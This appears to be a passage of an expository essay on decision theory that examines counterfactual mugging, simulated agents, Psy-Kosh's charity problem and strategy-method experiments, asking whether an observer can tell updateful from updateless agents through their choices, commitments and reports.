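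This works only if every copy computes the same function. If the guard decides by tossing a coin, the ten copies make ten separate tosses, one per colour, so the night doesn't show how often he opens on green. Some agents are also much easier to copy than others. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, points out that a predictor could easily duplicate the state of a program, because digital computers are designed to allow it. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a person. Neal thinks a close imitation may be possible in principle, but some people's choices could depend on details as small as whether a pencil lead breaks while they work out what to do.

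The copies supply the missing branches only if their inputs differ only in the lamp's colour. If each guard can also read a number on his gate, his input is "green at gate 4" rather than "green". Ten gates and ten colours make 100 possible inputs, and the ten guards show the responses to only ten of them. Nothing observed that night shows whether the guards ignore the number, so an onlooker would have to assume that they do to infer the rest. The onlooker must also see every gate, since watching only gate 4 reveals the response to one input.

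Using copies to supply the missing branch is much like giving a copy of a program a message that the original never received, except that the copies are now part of the agent's world. An agent that knows about them may have new reasons to act. Suppose Omega makes two copies of an agent, asks the first for $100, and pays the second $10,000 if the first agrees. The observer sees both sides of the deal, but handing over the $100 now causes somebody to receive $10,000, so a causal agent pays if it cares about the other copy as much as about itself. The observer therefore can't tell from this payment what the agent would do in the original puzzle, where nobody receives anything after tails.

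### When the agent may be the simulation

Omega may predict the agent's choice by simulating a copy of the agent. Suppose when the coin lands heads, Omega simulates the agent being told that the coin landed tails and being asked for $100. For the prediction to be reliable, the agent must be unable to tell the simulation from a real request. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) models similar problems, in which a simulator tests an agent and deploys it only if it behaves as intended. The paper places the simulated and real decisions in one *information set*, a group of decision points that the player cannot tell apart.

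An agent that hears the request could therefore be the original after tails or the simulation after heads. This is *self-locating uncertainty*, which means not knowing which of several copies, or which place in a known world, one is. Let *c* be the agent's credence, or degree of belief, that it is the simulation. If it is, paying earns the original $10,000 and costs nothing real. If it isn't, paying costs $100. An agent that cares about the original gains on average by paying when

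*c* × $10,000 > (1 − *c*) × $100,

which holds when *c* is above 100/10,100, or about 1%.

With a fair coin and one simulation, the natural value of *c* is one half, which makes paying worth $4,950. An updateless agent calculates the same figure before the toss. But an updateful causal agent can reach it here after hearing the request, so an observer who sees an agent pay can't conclude that the agent is updateless.

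The agent doesn't need to be sure that Omega uses a simulation. Suppose the agent is equally likely to be the original or the simulation if Omega uses one. Its credence in being the simulation is then half the chance that Omega uses one, so it should pay if it puts that chance above about 2%. However, the simulation has to affect the payout. If a friend promised to simulate the agent after heads, but Omega ignored the friend's simulation, that simulation would give a causal agent no reason to pay.

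Neal reaches a similar conclusion about Newcomb's problem. He argues that a predictor could be right 99.99% of the time only by simulating a person's thoughts in detail, so a causal agent facing the boxes may be the simulation. Taking one box gains the original $1,000,000 if the agent is the simulation and loses $1,000 if it is the original. At even odds, taking one box is worth $499,500 more than taking both. Neal holds that the agent should take both boxes if the predictor relies on statistical categories and no simulation.

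The causal agent took both transparent boxes because we assumed it knew it was the original. Suppose instead that a perfect predictor simulates the agent seeing a full box. If the agent sees a full box and expects to take both, it can infer that it is the simulation, because the predictor would never show a full box to an original that takes both. It then does better to leave the $1,000, since this puts a million dollars in the original's box. Leaving the $1,000 is the only choice the causal agent has no reason to change once it expects to make it.

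### Simulations that come in twos and threes

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines how far causal reasoning can reproduce the best plan in this way. It builds on a 1997 result by Piccione and Rubinstein, which applies to a causal agent that sets its credence in being at each decision point in proportion to the expected number of copies there. For such an agent, the plan that looked best beforehand is always ratifiable, meaning that an agent that expects to follow it sees no reason to depart from it. The paper extends this result to predictors that respond smoothly to the agent's probability of each action, provided that the copies randomise independently. If the predictor's response can jump, the result fails in some problems, and switching to any other theory of self-locating belief that meets two mild conditions does not prevent this.

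It also fails if the agent can tell the copies apart. In an example from the paper, twins wearing differently coloured shoes play a prisoner's dilemma against each other. Each twin knows which one it is, so a causal agent that considers only the positions matching what it sees won't treat its choice as its twin's choice too. The same is true of the ten guards, because a guard who sees a green lamp knows that he isn't the one who sees red.

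Even when the best plan is ratifiable, a worse one may be as well. *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* proves that the condition is necessary for the best plan but not sufficient. For example, suppose Omega asks for $101 on tails and offers $100 on heads. On heads it runs two simulations and pays only if both of them agree to pay. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth −$0.50, so an updateless agent refuses. A causal agent that hears the request has a credence of two thirds that it is a simulation. If it expects its other copies to pay, it values paying at

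(2/3) × $100 − (1/3) × $101 = $33,

and it pays. The updateful agent now pays and the updateless one refuses, which is the reverse of the usual pattern.

A causal agent can also refuse when paying is the better plan. Neal considers a predictor that runs three simulations and predicts whatever the majority do. If Omega does this with the usual $100 and $10,000, a causal agent that expects its other copies to refuse also refuses, because a single simulated payment wouldn't change the majority. The best plan is to pay with a probability of about 99.83%, which is worth four cents more than always paying. In Newcomb's problem, Neal finds that the best probability of taking one box is about 99.98%, which is worth eight cents more than always taking one box. Anyone who wants to infer an agent's decision theory from its answer therefore needs to know how many simulations the agent thinks Omega runs,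 and how it expects them to act.

### If the simulation does not care

So far we have assumed that the simulation wants the original to get the money. If it instead cares only about itself, nothing it does can help it, because Omega presumably switches it off soon afterwards. Neal says that such an agent should choose as though it were the original. A causal agent then refuses Omega, just as it does when simulations are not considered.

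Neal doubts that this indifference is coherent. He argues that someone who cares about "me" but not about people who closely resemble them has no reason to care about their own future self either. The indifferent agent could answer that its future self will remember being it, whereas the original will never remember having been the simulation. In any case, the agent needs very little concern for the original to pay. At even odds, valuing a dollar for the original at more than one cent is enough. Armstrong's anthropic decision theory also gives different answers for selfish and altruistic copies. He says the theory has certain practical benefits but does not claim it is ideal.

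The value of *c* is also open to dispute. Adlam questions whether there are privileged self-locating credences that people can use like ordinary probabilities. Someone who builds a duplicate of their own brain and switches it on might reasonably remain confident that they are the builder, even though the duplicate has the same memories and is just as confident. An agent with this attitude might put its chance of being Omega's simulation below 1%, and refuse.

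### Ten deciders and a charity

The conflict between calculating before and after an observation can also arise without simulations. A LessWrong user called Psy-Kosh devised an example with no predictors, copies or memory loss. In the version in *Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem*, ten people who want to help African children sit in separate rooms while someone tosses a fair coin. Heads makes one of them, picked at random, a "decider", and tails makes nine of them deciders. Each person learns only their own status, and each decider says "yea" or "nay". If the deciders all say yea, a charity gets $1,000 on tails and $100 on heads. If they all say nay, it gets $700 either way. If they disagree, it gets nothing.

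Beforehand, a plan to say yea is worth 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $100 = $550, and nay is worth $700, so the group should agree on nay. But someone who learns that they are a decider should think tails is 90% likely, because tails makes nine people deciders and heads makes only one. Saying yea then seems to be worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910, which is more than nay.

Both sums are correct averages, but $910 is the average donation over deciders and $550 is the average over tosses. There are 20 equally likely cases, because the coin has two results and any of the ten people might be the odd one out. Across those cases, 100 people learn that they are deciders, 90 of them after tails. The average over deciders is higher because it counts each $1,000 donation nine times, once for each decider. A decider could correct for this by counting only an equal share of the donation, which is a ninth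 of it after tails and all of it after heads. Yea is then worth 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110, and nay is worth 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140.

An outsider who opens one door at random and then decides for everybody should say yea if the person inside is a decider, with an expected payoff of $910. If the person is not a decider, heads is 90% likely and yea is worth only $190, so the outsider should say nay. Finding a decider is evidence about the coin because the outsider might not have found one. If a host always opened a door with a decider behind it, the outsider would learn nothing about the coin and should say nay. When the ten people choose a plan, their position is similar to the case with the host, since at least one of them will always be a decider and carry it out.

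The $910 also depends on what the other deciders say. If a decider assumes the others will say nay, saying yea is worth $10 and saying nay is worth $700. If the decider assumes the others will say yea, saying yea is worth $910 and saying nay is worth $70. A causal decider therefore says whatever they expect the others to say, and an evidential decider who expects everyone to reason alike says yea.

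An observer who hears "nay" can't tell an updateless decider from one that updated to 90% and then gave itself a ninth of the credit for the outcome. Observing all nine deciders doesn't help, because they received the same message and so show only the policy's response to that message. Extra copies reveal more of a policy only if they observe different things.

### From the charity to the mugging

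According to an argument from July 2026, counterfactual mugging is the limiting case of Psy-Kosh's problem. The argument rewrites the mugging step by step until it matches Psy-Kosh's problem. The table follows those steps with the usual amounts and adds a version with 1,000 copies. The copies share a bank account and all give the same answer. The last column shows how much paying is worth to an agent that has updated on the request and cares equally about the money in every branch.

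| Version | Who answers on heads | Value before the toss | Value after the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega predicts without simulating | nobody | $4,950 | −$100 |
| Omega simulates the agent on heads | a simulation | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Omega asks with a 90% chance on tails and 10% on heads | the agent, one time in ten | $4,950 | $910 |
| Omega asks nine of ten copies on tails and one on heads | one copy | $4,950 | $910 |
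| Omega asks 999 of 1,000 copies on tails and one on heads | one copy | $4,950 | −$89.90 |

The argument's assumption that the first two versions are equivalent holds for anyone who compares policies before the toss, but not for an updateful agent, for whom paying is worth −$100 in the first version and $4,950 in the second. Such an agent can therefore refuse in the first and pay in the second without inconsistency.

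In the third version, Omega no longer needs to run a simulation, but it still needs some kind of prediction, because the agent's answer has to count even when Omega doesn't ask. An updateful agent pays if the chance that Omega asks on heads is above about 1%, the same threshold as for the simulation.

Replacing these chances with copies leaves the sums unchanged, but now a copy always answers on heads. As the number of copies grows, the chance that Omega asks any particular copy on heads approaches zero, but Omega still asks one of them. In the original mugging, it asks nobody on heads. The expected value after the request approaches −$100, so the mugging is the limit of the series in terms of expected value. But someone who pays because a real copy might be answering on heads has no such reason to pay in the mugging.

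The final step replaces the copies with ten different people and the shared account with a charity. Compared with nay, saying yea gains the charity $300 on tails and loses it $600 on heads. Saying nay is therefore like paying $300 on tails for a reward of $600 on heads, which is the structure of the mugging with different amounts. Before the toss, saying nay is worth 0.5 × $600 − 0.5 × $300 = $150. To a decider who has updated, it is worth 0.1 × $600 − 0.9 × $300 = −$210, and this value approaches −$300 if the group grows in the same way.

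Saying nay is easier to accept because every decider wants the charity to have the money, whichever way the coin fell. A participant in the discussion of Psy-Kosh's problem proposed a version of the mugging without a shared goal. Two people care nothing about each other. A coin picks one of them, who is asked for $100, and if that person agrees, the other receives $10,000. Both would gladly sign a contract beforehand, but without one, the person picked has no selfish reason to pay. An observer who hears someone say nay for the charity therefore can't be confident that the same person would pay Omega.

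### Agents that nobody runs

Benja Fallenstein, Soares's co-author on policy selection, uses one simple updateless theory for both kinds of problem. Like the version McAllister wrote down, it picks the policy with the highest expected utility under the prior probabilities. It needs only the possible worlds, the situations in which the agent might have to choose, the actions available in each situation, and the outcome of every policy in every world. It doesn't specify which situations arise in which world. Fallenstein acknowledges that this hides why anyone would object to the theory's answer in the mugging, because it omits the fact that Omega never asks in one of the worlds.

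Fallenstein also gives a more extreme form of Psy-Kosh's problem. Omega gathers a million people and tosses a coin with a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, Omega asks all of them to choose H or T, and humanity survives only if they all choose H. If it lands tails, Omega asks one person at random, and humanity survives only if that person chooses T. Anyone Omega asks should now think that heads is about 1,000 times as likely as tails. But humanity has a 0.1% chance of survival if they all act on this and choose H, compared with 99.9% if they all choose T.

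Fallenstein introduces the *l-zombie*, or logical zombie, to explain why the agent should give weight to worlds that its observation rules out. An l-zombie is a person who could have existed but doesn't, because nobody runs the program that would compute that person's thoughts. The program would conclude "I have experiences, so I exist", as real people do, but it would be wrong. This mistake is usually harmless, because a program that nobody runs doesn't affect anything. But the mistake has consequences if Omega can work out the program's answer without running it in full, and acts on that answer. In the mugging, the agent that receives the request is an l-zombie if the coin lands heads, and its answer decides whether the real agent gets $10,000.

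This idea changed Fallenstein's mind about another case. Omega says that it tossed its coin a million years ago and would have turned the sky green if the coin had landed the other way. Everyone has always seen a blue sky, so nobody ever had a reason to commit to paying. Fallenstein at first concluded that one shouldn't pay, but later concluded that one should, because Omega could have predicted the blue-sky people's answer even in a world where they never existed.

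One objection is that a procedure has no output unless somebody runs it. This is the earlier dispute about whether a program's entries exist, and most people who accept that pi has digits nobody has calculated will probably accept the output too. It is harder to say why an agent should care about worlds in which it is an l-zombie. It might care about them only a little. If it gives an unrealised dollar a weight of w compared with a real one, it pays Omega when w is above 1%, so an observer who sees it pay at the usual amounts can't tell whether it is fully updateless or has a weight of 2%. If Omega asked for $100 and offered $101, only an agent with a weight above about 99% would pay. An observer would therefore learn more from smaller rewards, at least about an agent that is sure it isn't a simulation.

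### A quantum coin

In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the subject of *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, every possible outcome of a quantum measurement occurs. If Omega uses a quantum measurement as its coin, one version of the agent faces the request and another can receive the $10,000. Bruce (2004) concludes in *Schrödinger's Rabbits* that a decision must take into account what happens to many versions of the person making it.

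This removes the complaint that nobody exists to enjoy the reward. *Counterfactual Mugging* keeps that complaint in place by excluding such parallel worlds. An evidential agent that cares about its other version now pays even after seeing tails, because its payment is evidence that the other version is $10,000 richer. Nothing a causal agent does after the split affects the other branch, so it still refuses unless it thinks it may be a simulation. As with simulations, the observer can see an updateful agent pay.

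The many-worlds interpretation helps only with branches that have some quantum chance of occurring. An ordinary coin may land the same way in nearly all the worlds that share the conditions of the toss, and the twentieth digit of pi after the decimal point is 6 in every one of them. If a predictor never errs in any world, no version of an agent that takes both boxes ever sees a full one.

With a quantum coin, the agent actually answers Omega's request in the tails branch, whichever branch an observer is in. But the measurement splits the observer along with the agent. The version in the tails branch sees whether the agent pays, while the version in the heads branch sees only whether Omega pays, and the two cannot communicate.

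## Do commitments and stated plans reveal what the agent would do?

An observer in the heads branch can't see what the agent does after tails, but they could have asked the agent about it before the toss. How much the answer reveals depends on whether it binds the agent. A *binding commitment* is an arrangement, such as a contract with a heavy penalty, that settles the agent's later choice. A stated plan leaves the agent free to do something else. The table compares both with the choice itself, assuming that Omega forecasts accurately and that the agent can foresee how it will act.

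| Agent | Free binding commitment to pay, offered before the toss | Honest forecast, made before the toss | Choice after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful | accepts | "I will refuse" | refuses |
| Updateless | gains nothing from it, but can accept | "I will pay" | pays |

The two agents would choose differently after tails, but if the coin lands heads, neither makes that choice. Their forecasts of what they would do after tails also differ, and each agent has its forecast however the coin lands. It is hard, though, to give an agent a reason to state its forecast honestly.

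### Commitments that every agent accepts

A signed contract to pay doesn't show what the agent would have done without one. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 more in expectation than a policy of refusing, so every agent that maximises expected value would rather be one that pays. A causal agent signs because its signature causes Omega to forecast payment, and an evidential agent signs because its signature is evidence of that forecast. MacDermott and colleagues make the same point about the transparent boxes, where causal and evidential agents would both commit to leaving the $1,000 beside a full box.

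This assumes that Omega makes its forecast after the offer. Suppose instead that the contract arrives after Omega has forecast what the agent will finally do, but before the toss. A causal agent now declines, because signing can't change the forecast and costs an average of 0.5 × $100 = $50. An evidential agent still signs. The offer then distinguishes causal from evidential reasoning, but an updateful evidential agent and an updateless one both sign.

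The contract is more informative if the agent has to pay for it. A functional agent already acts as though it had committed itself, which *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) calls "costless commitment". If Omega predicts perfectly, an updateless agent should pay nothing to be bound, while an updateful agent that foresees its own refusal should pay up to $4,950.

An updateless agent may still buy a contract if Omega is fallible. Suppose Omega forecasts an uncommitted agent correctly 90% of the time but never misreads a contract. Without a contract, an updateless agent pays when asked and can expect 0.5 × 0.9 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,450, while an updateful agent refuses and can expect $500 from Omega's mistakes. With a contract, either agent can expect $4,950, so the contract is worth $500 to the updateless agent and $4,450 to the updateful one. At a price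 between those values, only the updateful agent should buy.

Visible commitments are also useful when nobody is unusually good at prediction. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game that it calls equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Alice receives a high or a low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If she always hides the card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents. If she shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses nothing on low cards and a dollar on high ones, an average of 50 cents. Before the deal, Alice would want to commit visibly to hiding her card, whichever theory she follows. Once she holds a low card, showing it would save her 25 cents, so without a commitment only an updateless Alice keeps it hidden.

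Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, in *When Fair Isn't Fair*, studied a similar reversal in people. An option is fair *ex ante* if it gives people fair chances before an uncertain event, and fair *ex post* if what they end up with is fair. Participants most commonly chose the ex ante fair option when they decided before the event and switched to the ex post fair option when they decided after it, so their first choice was a poor guide to their second.

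The switch could be a lapse that people would like to prevent, or it could come from a simple rule they apply at whatever stage they are in. People who see it as a lapse should want to bind themselves, while those who follow the rule should plan to switch and have no use for a commitment. *When Fair Isn't Fair* examines people's plans and their demand for commitment, and concludes that the most common attitude is a consistent preference for a simple rule. Such people would accurately tell an observer what they will do later, even though it differs from the choice they make beforehand.

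### Asking for a whole plan

Experimental economists have a standard way to collect choices for branches that don't occur, called the *strategy method*, which goes back to Reinhard Selten in 1967. A person states a choice for every situation before learning which one is real, and the experimenter carries out the choice for the situation that arises. Under the *direct-response method*, a person chooses only in the situation that has arisen. *The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011) describes a game in which a first player could either end the game or pass the decision to a second player. Only five of 66 first players passed it on, so direct response would have produced five choices by second players, while the strategy method produced 66.

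If an experimenter used this method on counterfactual mugging, each participant would state before the toss whether they would pay after tails. If the coin landed tails, the experimenter would take $100 from everyone who had answered "pay". The answer would be a binding commitment, so an updateful participant who wants the most money should also answer "pay". The method fills in the missing entry but removes the difference between updateful and updateless participants that the experimenter wanted to measure.

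In an ordinary game, standard theory predicts no such effect, because the first player moves without seeing the second player's answers and so can't be influenced by them. The second player may as well state, for each situation, what they would choose on reaching it. But Omega's payment depends on what the agent would do after tails, which a binding answer determines. So even if the two methods always gave the same results in ordinary games, that would not show that they give the same results in Omega's case.

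### How far the method changes behaviour

Even in ordinary games, people don't always answer as the theory predicts. Brandts and Charness collected 29 comparisons of the two methods. The table breaks down their tally by how many separate situations participants had to answer for.

| Comparisons | No difference | Mixed evidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 16 | 9 | 4 |
| 13 with one or two situations | 6 | 3 | 4 |
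| 16 with three or more | 10 | 6 | 0 |

All four clear differences came from experiments with at most two situations. Three of them came from games that people played only once, though the survey found no statistically significant pattern there. Whether a game involved emotions made no clear difference overall, but whether it involved punishment did. In all five studies that compared punishment or the rejection of unfair offers, people punished more when they were responding to something that had happened. In one of them, 42% punished a selfish first player when punishment was cheap, and nobody did under the strategy method. According to the survey, the studies are few and journals may have favoured some results over others.

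Two of the surveyed experiments resemble counterfactual mugging in that chance selects the branch. In the first, three people each had a two-thirds chance of winning some money. Some participants decided before the draw how much they would give to the losers if they won, and others decided after learning that they had won. The gifts did not differ between the two groups. In the second, people chose how much insurance to buy for each of seven amounts of money they might receive, then learned the amount and could change their minds, which two of 63 did.

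These results don't show that people are updateless. A winner's gift costs the winner the same before and after the draw, and no one rewards the winner in another branch for being willing to give it. Updateful and updateless participants with the same concern for losers should therefore give the same amount at either time. None of the tasks in the survey includes a predictor, so none makes updateful and updateless choices differ.

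The largest later comparison is *Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026), an online experiment with over 8,000 participants. It used a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first, and a simple *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes a division of money and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. The choice of method did not appear to change how often second players rewarded cooperation or rejected unfair offers. However, second players rewarded defection and rejected fair offers less often under the strategy method, which the paper interprets as fewer mistakes.

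In *Strategy vs. Direct Response Method*, Chen and Roel (2019) had registered a plan for an experiment of the same design. They proposed that people might use the strategy method to look good, because a selfish person who thinks the other player is unlikely to cooperate can promise to reward cooperation and will probably never have to do it. The 2026 results show no overall shift of this kind, but the possibility matters for any branch that seldom occurs.

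The form of the question can also affect the answer. In *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025) had 192 people play six versions of a game in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop and keep the larger share of the money or pass. Each player had up to three turns. Under direct response, play revealed a player's intended stopping point in only 63% of cases, often because the other player had stopped first. Under the full strategy method, players made a decision for all three turns, including turns that their own earlier decision to stop would rule out. Under the reduced strategy method, they chose one of four plans: stop at the first, second or third turn, or never stop.

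The full method gave nearly the same results as direct response overall, with games ending on average at stage 3.86 of a possible seven. Under the reduced method they ended at stage 4.00, a small but statistically significant delay. Hu and colleagues attribute the delay partly to how people imagine an unthinking opponent. An opponent who decides at random turn by turn stops at the first turn half the time, while one who picks a plan at random from the reduced method's menu stops there a quarter of the time. If people expect opponents to stop later, they have more reason to pass. This account correctly predicts that games end later under the reduced method, but not which games show the largest delay. Hu and colleagues could explain that pattern better when they also allowed for random errors in people's choices.

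### When an answer matters in other branches

Chen and Schonger explain in *Invariance of Equilibrium to the Strategy Method I* why the two methods can differ even for people who make no mistakes. Both methods pay the same money, but people also care about things such as duty and self-image, so a choice stated for one situation can affect how a person feels in another.

In their example, a proposer has 50 to divide and offers the responder either 10 or 25. The responder gets an extra benefit *b*, worth less than 10, from neither accepting the low offer nor having agreed in advance to accept it. Under direct response, a responder who receives the low offer accepts it, because 10 is more than *b*. Under the strategy method, let *p* be the responder's probability that the offer is low. The two plans are worth

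- accept either offer: 10*p* + 25(1 − *p*) = 25 − 15*p*
- accept only the high offer: *b* + 25(1 − *p*) = 25 + *b* − 25*p*.

The responder should insist on the high offer whenever *p*, the probability of the low offer, is below *b*/10. If *b* is 4, they plan to refuse the low offer as long as they think it less than 40% likely, but they would accept it if it arrived. When the high offer comes, they enjoy being someone who would have refused the low one, without having to refuse it. Their self-image plays much the same role as Omega, because they benefit in one branch from what they planned to do in another.

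*Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method II* (Chen and Schonger, 2023) reports experiments that found large differences between direct response and the strategy method. In an online ultimatum game, the economists randomly assigned responders to one method or the other without telling the proposers which. Responders accepted about 20 percentage points more often under direct response. In a laboratory version with 418 participants, the gap was 18 points after allowing for the size of the offer. It grew to 27 points when the instructions called the proposer a "dictator" and the responder a "subject", as acceptance rose slightly under direct response and fell slightly under the strategy method. In a trust game, where one player sends money that the experimenter triples and the other decides how much to return, responders returned $1.85 for each dollar sent under direct response and $0.66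 under the strategy method.

The ultimatum results are the opposite of those in the survey, where people rejected unfair offers more often under direct response. The experiment with over 8,000 participants found no change in such rejections. Even the direction of the bias varies between experiments, so an experimenter can't correct strategy-method answers by a standard amount.

### A bet that nobody settles

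If a binding answer changes the problem, an experimenter might try a bet instead. Someone who can win money by predicting a choice correctly has a reason to reveal what they expect. Siniscalchi (2022), in *Structural Rationality in Dynamic Games*, shows why such a bet fails for a branch that never occurs.

Suppose Ann can enter a game or stay out of it. If she stays out, she and Bob get 2 each. If she enters, each of them chooses B or S without seeing the other's choice. If both choose B, Ann gets 3 and Bob gets 1. If both choose S, Ann gets 1 and Bob gets 3. If their choices differ, both get nothing. Ann expects Bob to choose S, so she stays out. Now suppose an experimenter tries to confirm this expectation by offering her a bet on Bob's choice. Ann knows she will stay out, so Bob will never choose and nobody will settle the bet. She therefore has no reason to bet on what she really expects.

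Forcing Ann to enter would settle the bet but could change her expectations. If she gives up a guaranteed 2 to enter, Bob can infer that she hopes for 3, and he should choose B. If the experimenter removes the option of staying out, Bob learns nothing from her entry, and he may well choose S.

Siniscalchi's solution is to have everyone report a plan and to settle the bets on the reports, which exist whatever happens in the game. His mechanism has four steps:

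1. Each player privately reports a complete plan and places any bets.
2. The experimenter picks one player at random to play the original game, and carries out the reported plans of the others.
3. The selected player moves freely and may depart from their own report.
4. The selected player receives one of three prizes with equal probability: the payoff from the game, the payoff from the bet, or a small bonus if their play was consistent with their report.

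Unlike an answer under the strategy method, the report doesn't bind the player. The bonus gives the player a reason to predict accurately what they will do. If the game never reaches one of the situations in the plan, nothing contradicts the report there, so the player still qualifies for the bonus.

### Treating every situation as possible

The mechanism works only if players take seriously the situations they don't expect. Suppose Bob is certain that Ann will stay out, and the experimenter asks him to bet on what she would choose if she entered. He expects the experimenter to call off the bet whichever side he takes, so he loses nothing by betting against his own opinion. The usual standard of *sequential rationality* allows this, because it requires only that each choice be best given what the player believes when making it.

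Siniscalchi therefore proposes a stricter standard, *structural rationality*. A series of beliefs can approach the player's actual beliefs while always giving a positive probability to every situation in which the player might have to move. A strategy is structurally rational if, for at least one such series, it has the highest expected payoff from the start of the game under every belief in the series.

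In a simple example, Ann can take $2 or pass to Bob. She is certain that Bob will then end the game, which also gives her $2. If he passed back instead, she could choose between $4 and $3. Sequential rationality allows her to take the $2, because she expects $2 either way. Structural rationality requires her to pass and plan on taking the $4, because any chance of Bob passing back would make this plan better than taking the $2.

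Siniscalchi proves that the mechanism doesn't change players' incentives if they are structurally rational and expect others to report the same strategies they would expect them to play in the original game. Their bets then reveal their beliefs, and their reported plans match how they play.

Structural rationality resembles updateless choice in that it compares whole strategies from the start of the game. Siniscalchi proves that a structurally rational strategy is also best, given the player's beliefs at the time, in every situation that the strategy allows. Choosing a strategy at the start doesn't conflict with choosing on updated beliefs in his games because the other players, unlike Omega, don't respond to the player's policy.

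### Asking before the coin lands

Siniscalchi doesn't discuss predictors, so the following application to counterfactual mugging is not his. Before the toss, the agent reports whether it will pay if Omega asks, but the report isn't binding. The experimenter pays the agent a $1 bonus unless its actions contradict the report. Omega ignores the report and predicts what the agent would do if asked.

On heads, Omega doesn't ask, so the agent keeps the bonus whatever it reported. On tails, the agent keeps it only if the report was right. The table gives the expected bonus.

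| What the agent would do after tails | Reports "pay" | Reports "refuse" |
|---|---|---|
| refuse | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| pay | $1.00 | $0.50 |

An updateful agent that foresees its refusal should report "refuse". Before the toss it would like to be an agent that pays, but reporting "pay" doesn't make it one, because after tails it would still have to give up $100 to keep a $1 bonus. An updateless agent should report "pay". If the coin then lands heads, the observer knows what each agent would have done after tails, even though Omega never asked for the money.

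The bonus must stay below $100, because a larger one would turn the report into a binding commitment. If the bonus is $150, an updateful agent that has reported "pay" gains $50 by paying after tails, so it pays. Omega foresees this, so the agent does best to report "pay" before the toss. Every agent therefore makes the same commitment.

Even an honest report reveals only what the agent would do, not why. An updateful agent may expect to pay because it expects to wonder whether it is Omega's simulation, and it should say so. The observer would still have to work out which decision theory led to that answer.

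### When the predictor never errs

With the transparent boxes and a perfect predictor, an agent that would take both boxes on seeing a full box always finds that box empty. The observer wants to know what the agent would do if the box were full, but no event can contradict the agent's report about that case. The agent gets the bonus whether it truthfully reports "take both" or falsely reports "leave the $1,000", so the bonus gives it no reason to report truthfully. A slight wish to seem principled could decide which it reports.

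Structural rationality would restore the incentive to report honestly. If the agent gives any positive probability to finding a full box despite its policy, a false report risks losing the bonus, so an honest one is better. But an agent that is certain the predictor never errs gives that event zero probability. For the incentive to work, the agent has to treat the predictor as only almost perfect, which departs slightly from the problem as stated.

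A predictor that actually errs provides the incentive without this assumption, for the same reason that noise can expose a wrong forecast over repeated trials. However, the incentive may be tiny. With an error rate of 1%, a false report costs the agent 1% of the bonus, or one cent if the bonus is $1. For the bomb in the left-hand box, an agent that would take Left with the bomb in view loses only 10⁻²⁴ of the bonus by denying that it would. A larger bonus would strengthen the incentive, but it must not be large enough to change what the agent would do if the branch occurred. The observer depends more on the agent's report when the branch is rarer, which is also when the agent has less to lose by a false report.

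### Reports meant for the predictor

The agent may also misreport because it hopes to influence Omega. Suppose the agent would refuse to pay, but reporting "pay" raises the chance of a favourable forecast by *d*. On average, the false report gains the agent 0.5 × *d* × $10,000 and loses it half the bonus. Honesty is better only if the bonus is more than $10,000 × *d*. Since the bonus must also stay below $100, no bonus can keep this agent honest if *d* is one percentage point or more.

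A perfect Omega would pose no such problem, because it would know what the agent was going to do even if the report was false, but the agent has to believe this. If the agent thinks there is a 2% chance that Omega simply trusts the report, *d* is already two percentage points. The experimenter could seal the report until Omega has made its forecast, but an agent that thinks Omega has extraordinary powers might doubt that this would stop Omega from reading it.

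In Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver asks the agent whether it will pay on reaching the city. A driver who detects lies usually recognises a false promise. But if the driver took passengers at their word, both agents that would pay and agents that wouldn't would say yes, so the answer wouldn't reveal what the agent would do.

An agent that would give in to blackmail has good reason to announce that it never pays, because a blackmailer who believes this will leave it alone. This is the opposite of the false "I would pay" told to Omega, but an updateless agent could truthfully say both. An observer should therefore be wary when an agent describes itself as updateless to someone who can reward or threaten it. If an agent tells Omega that it would refuse, the observer has more reason to believe it, since the admission may cost the agent $10,000.

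### Agents that misjudge themselves

An agent can honestly report what it would do and still be wrong. In some of the experiments that Brandts and Charness surveyed, people stated a plan and could revise it when the situation arose. In one trust game, 12 of 80 responders revised their plans, although doing so cost them a little. Half of them returned more than planned and half returned less. In an ultimatum game with 60 rounds, responders revised their minimum acceptable offer 5.9% of the time, most often when the actual offer fell just short of it.

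Errors of this size matter when few agents would pay. Suppose that 20 agents in a group of 100 would pay Omega, and that all 100 report honestly, but 15% of payers and 15% of refusers misjudge what they would do. Then 17 of the 20 payers report "pay", and so do 12 of the 80 refusers. Only 17 of the 29 who report "pay", or about 59%, would do so. Of the 71 who report "refuse", 68 would refuse, or about 96%.

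People may also tend to overestimate their willingness to punish. In another surveyed experiment, successive players could cooperate with one another, and each submitted a strategy and also made an actual choice. The strategy and the choice conflicted for three of 31 players, and for eight of 30 when the experimenters recommended a strategy that punished any failure to cooperate. Typically these players had adopted the recommended strategy but then cooperated when it called for punishment. People who sincerely plan to resist blackmail might misjudge themselves in the same way, since refusing, like punishing, means following a policy that hurts them after it has failed as a deterrent.

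An evidential agent that is unsure of its own conduct has a further reason to report "pay". If it regards the report as evidence that it will pay, the report is also evidence that Omega will reward it. Being a payer rather than a refuser is worth $4,950 before the toss, while a false report costs at most 50 cents on average, out of a $1 bonus. The agent should therefore report "pay" if doing so raises its estimate of the probability that it will pay by more than about 0.01 percentage points. The bonus is then too small to stop the agent from reporting what it would like to learn about itself.

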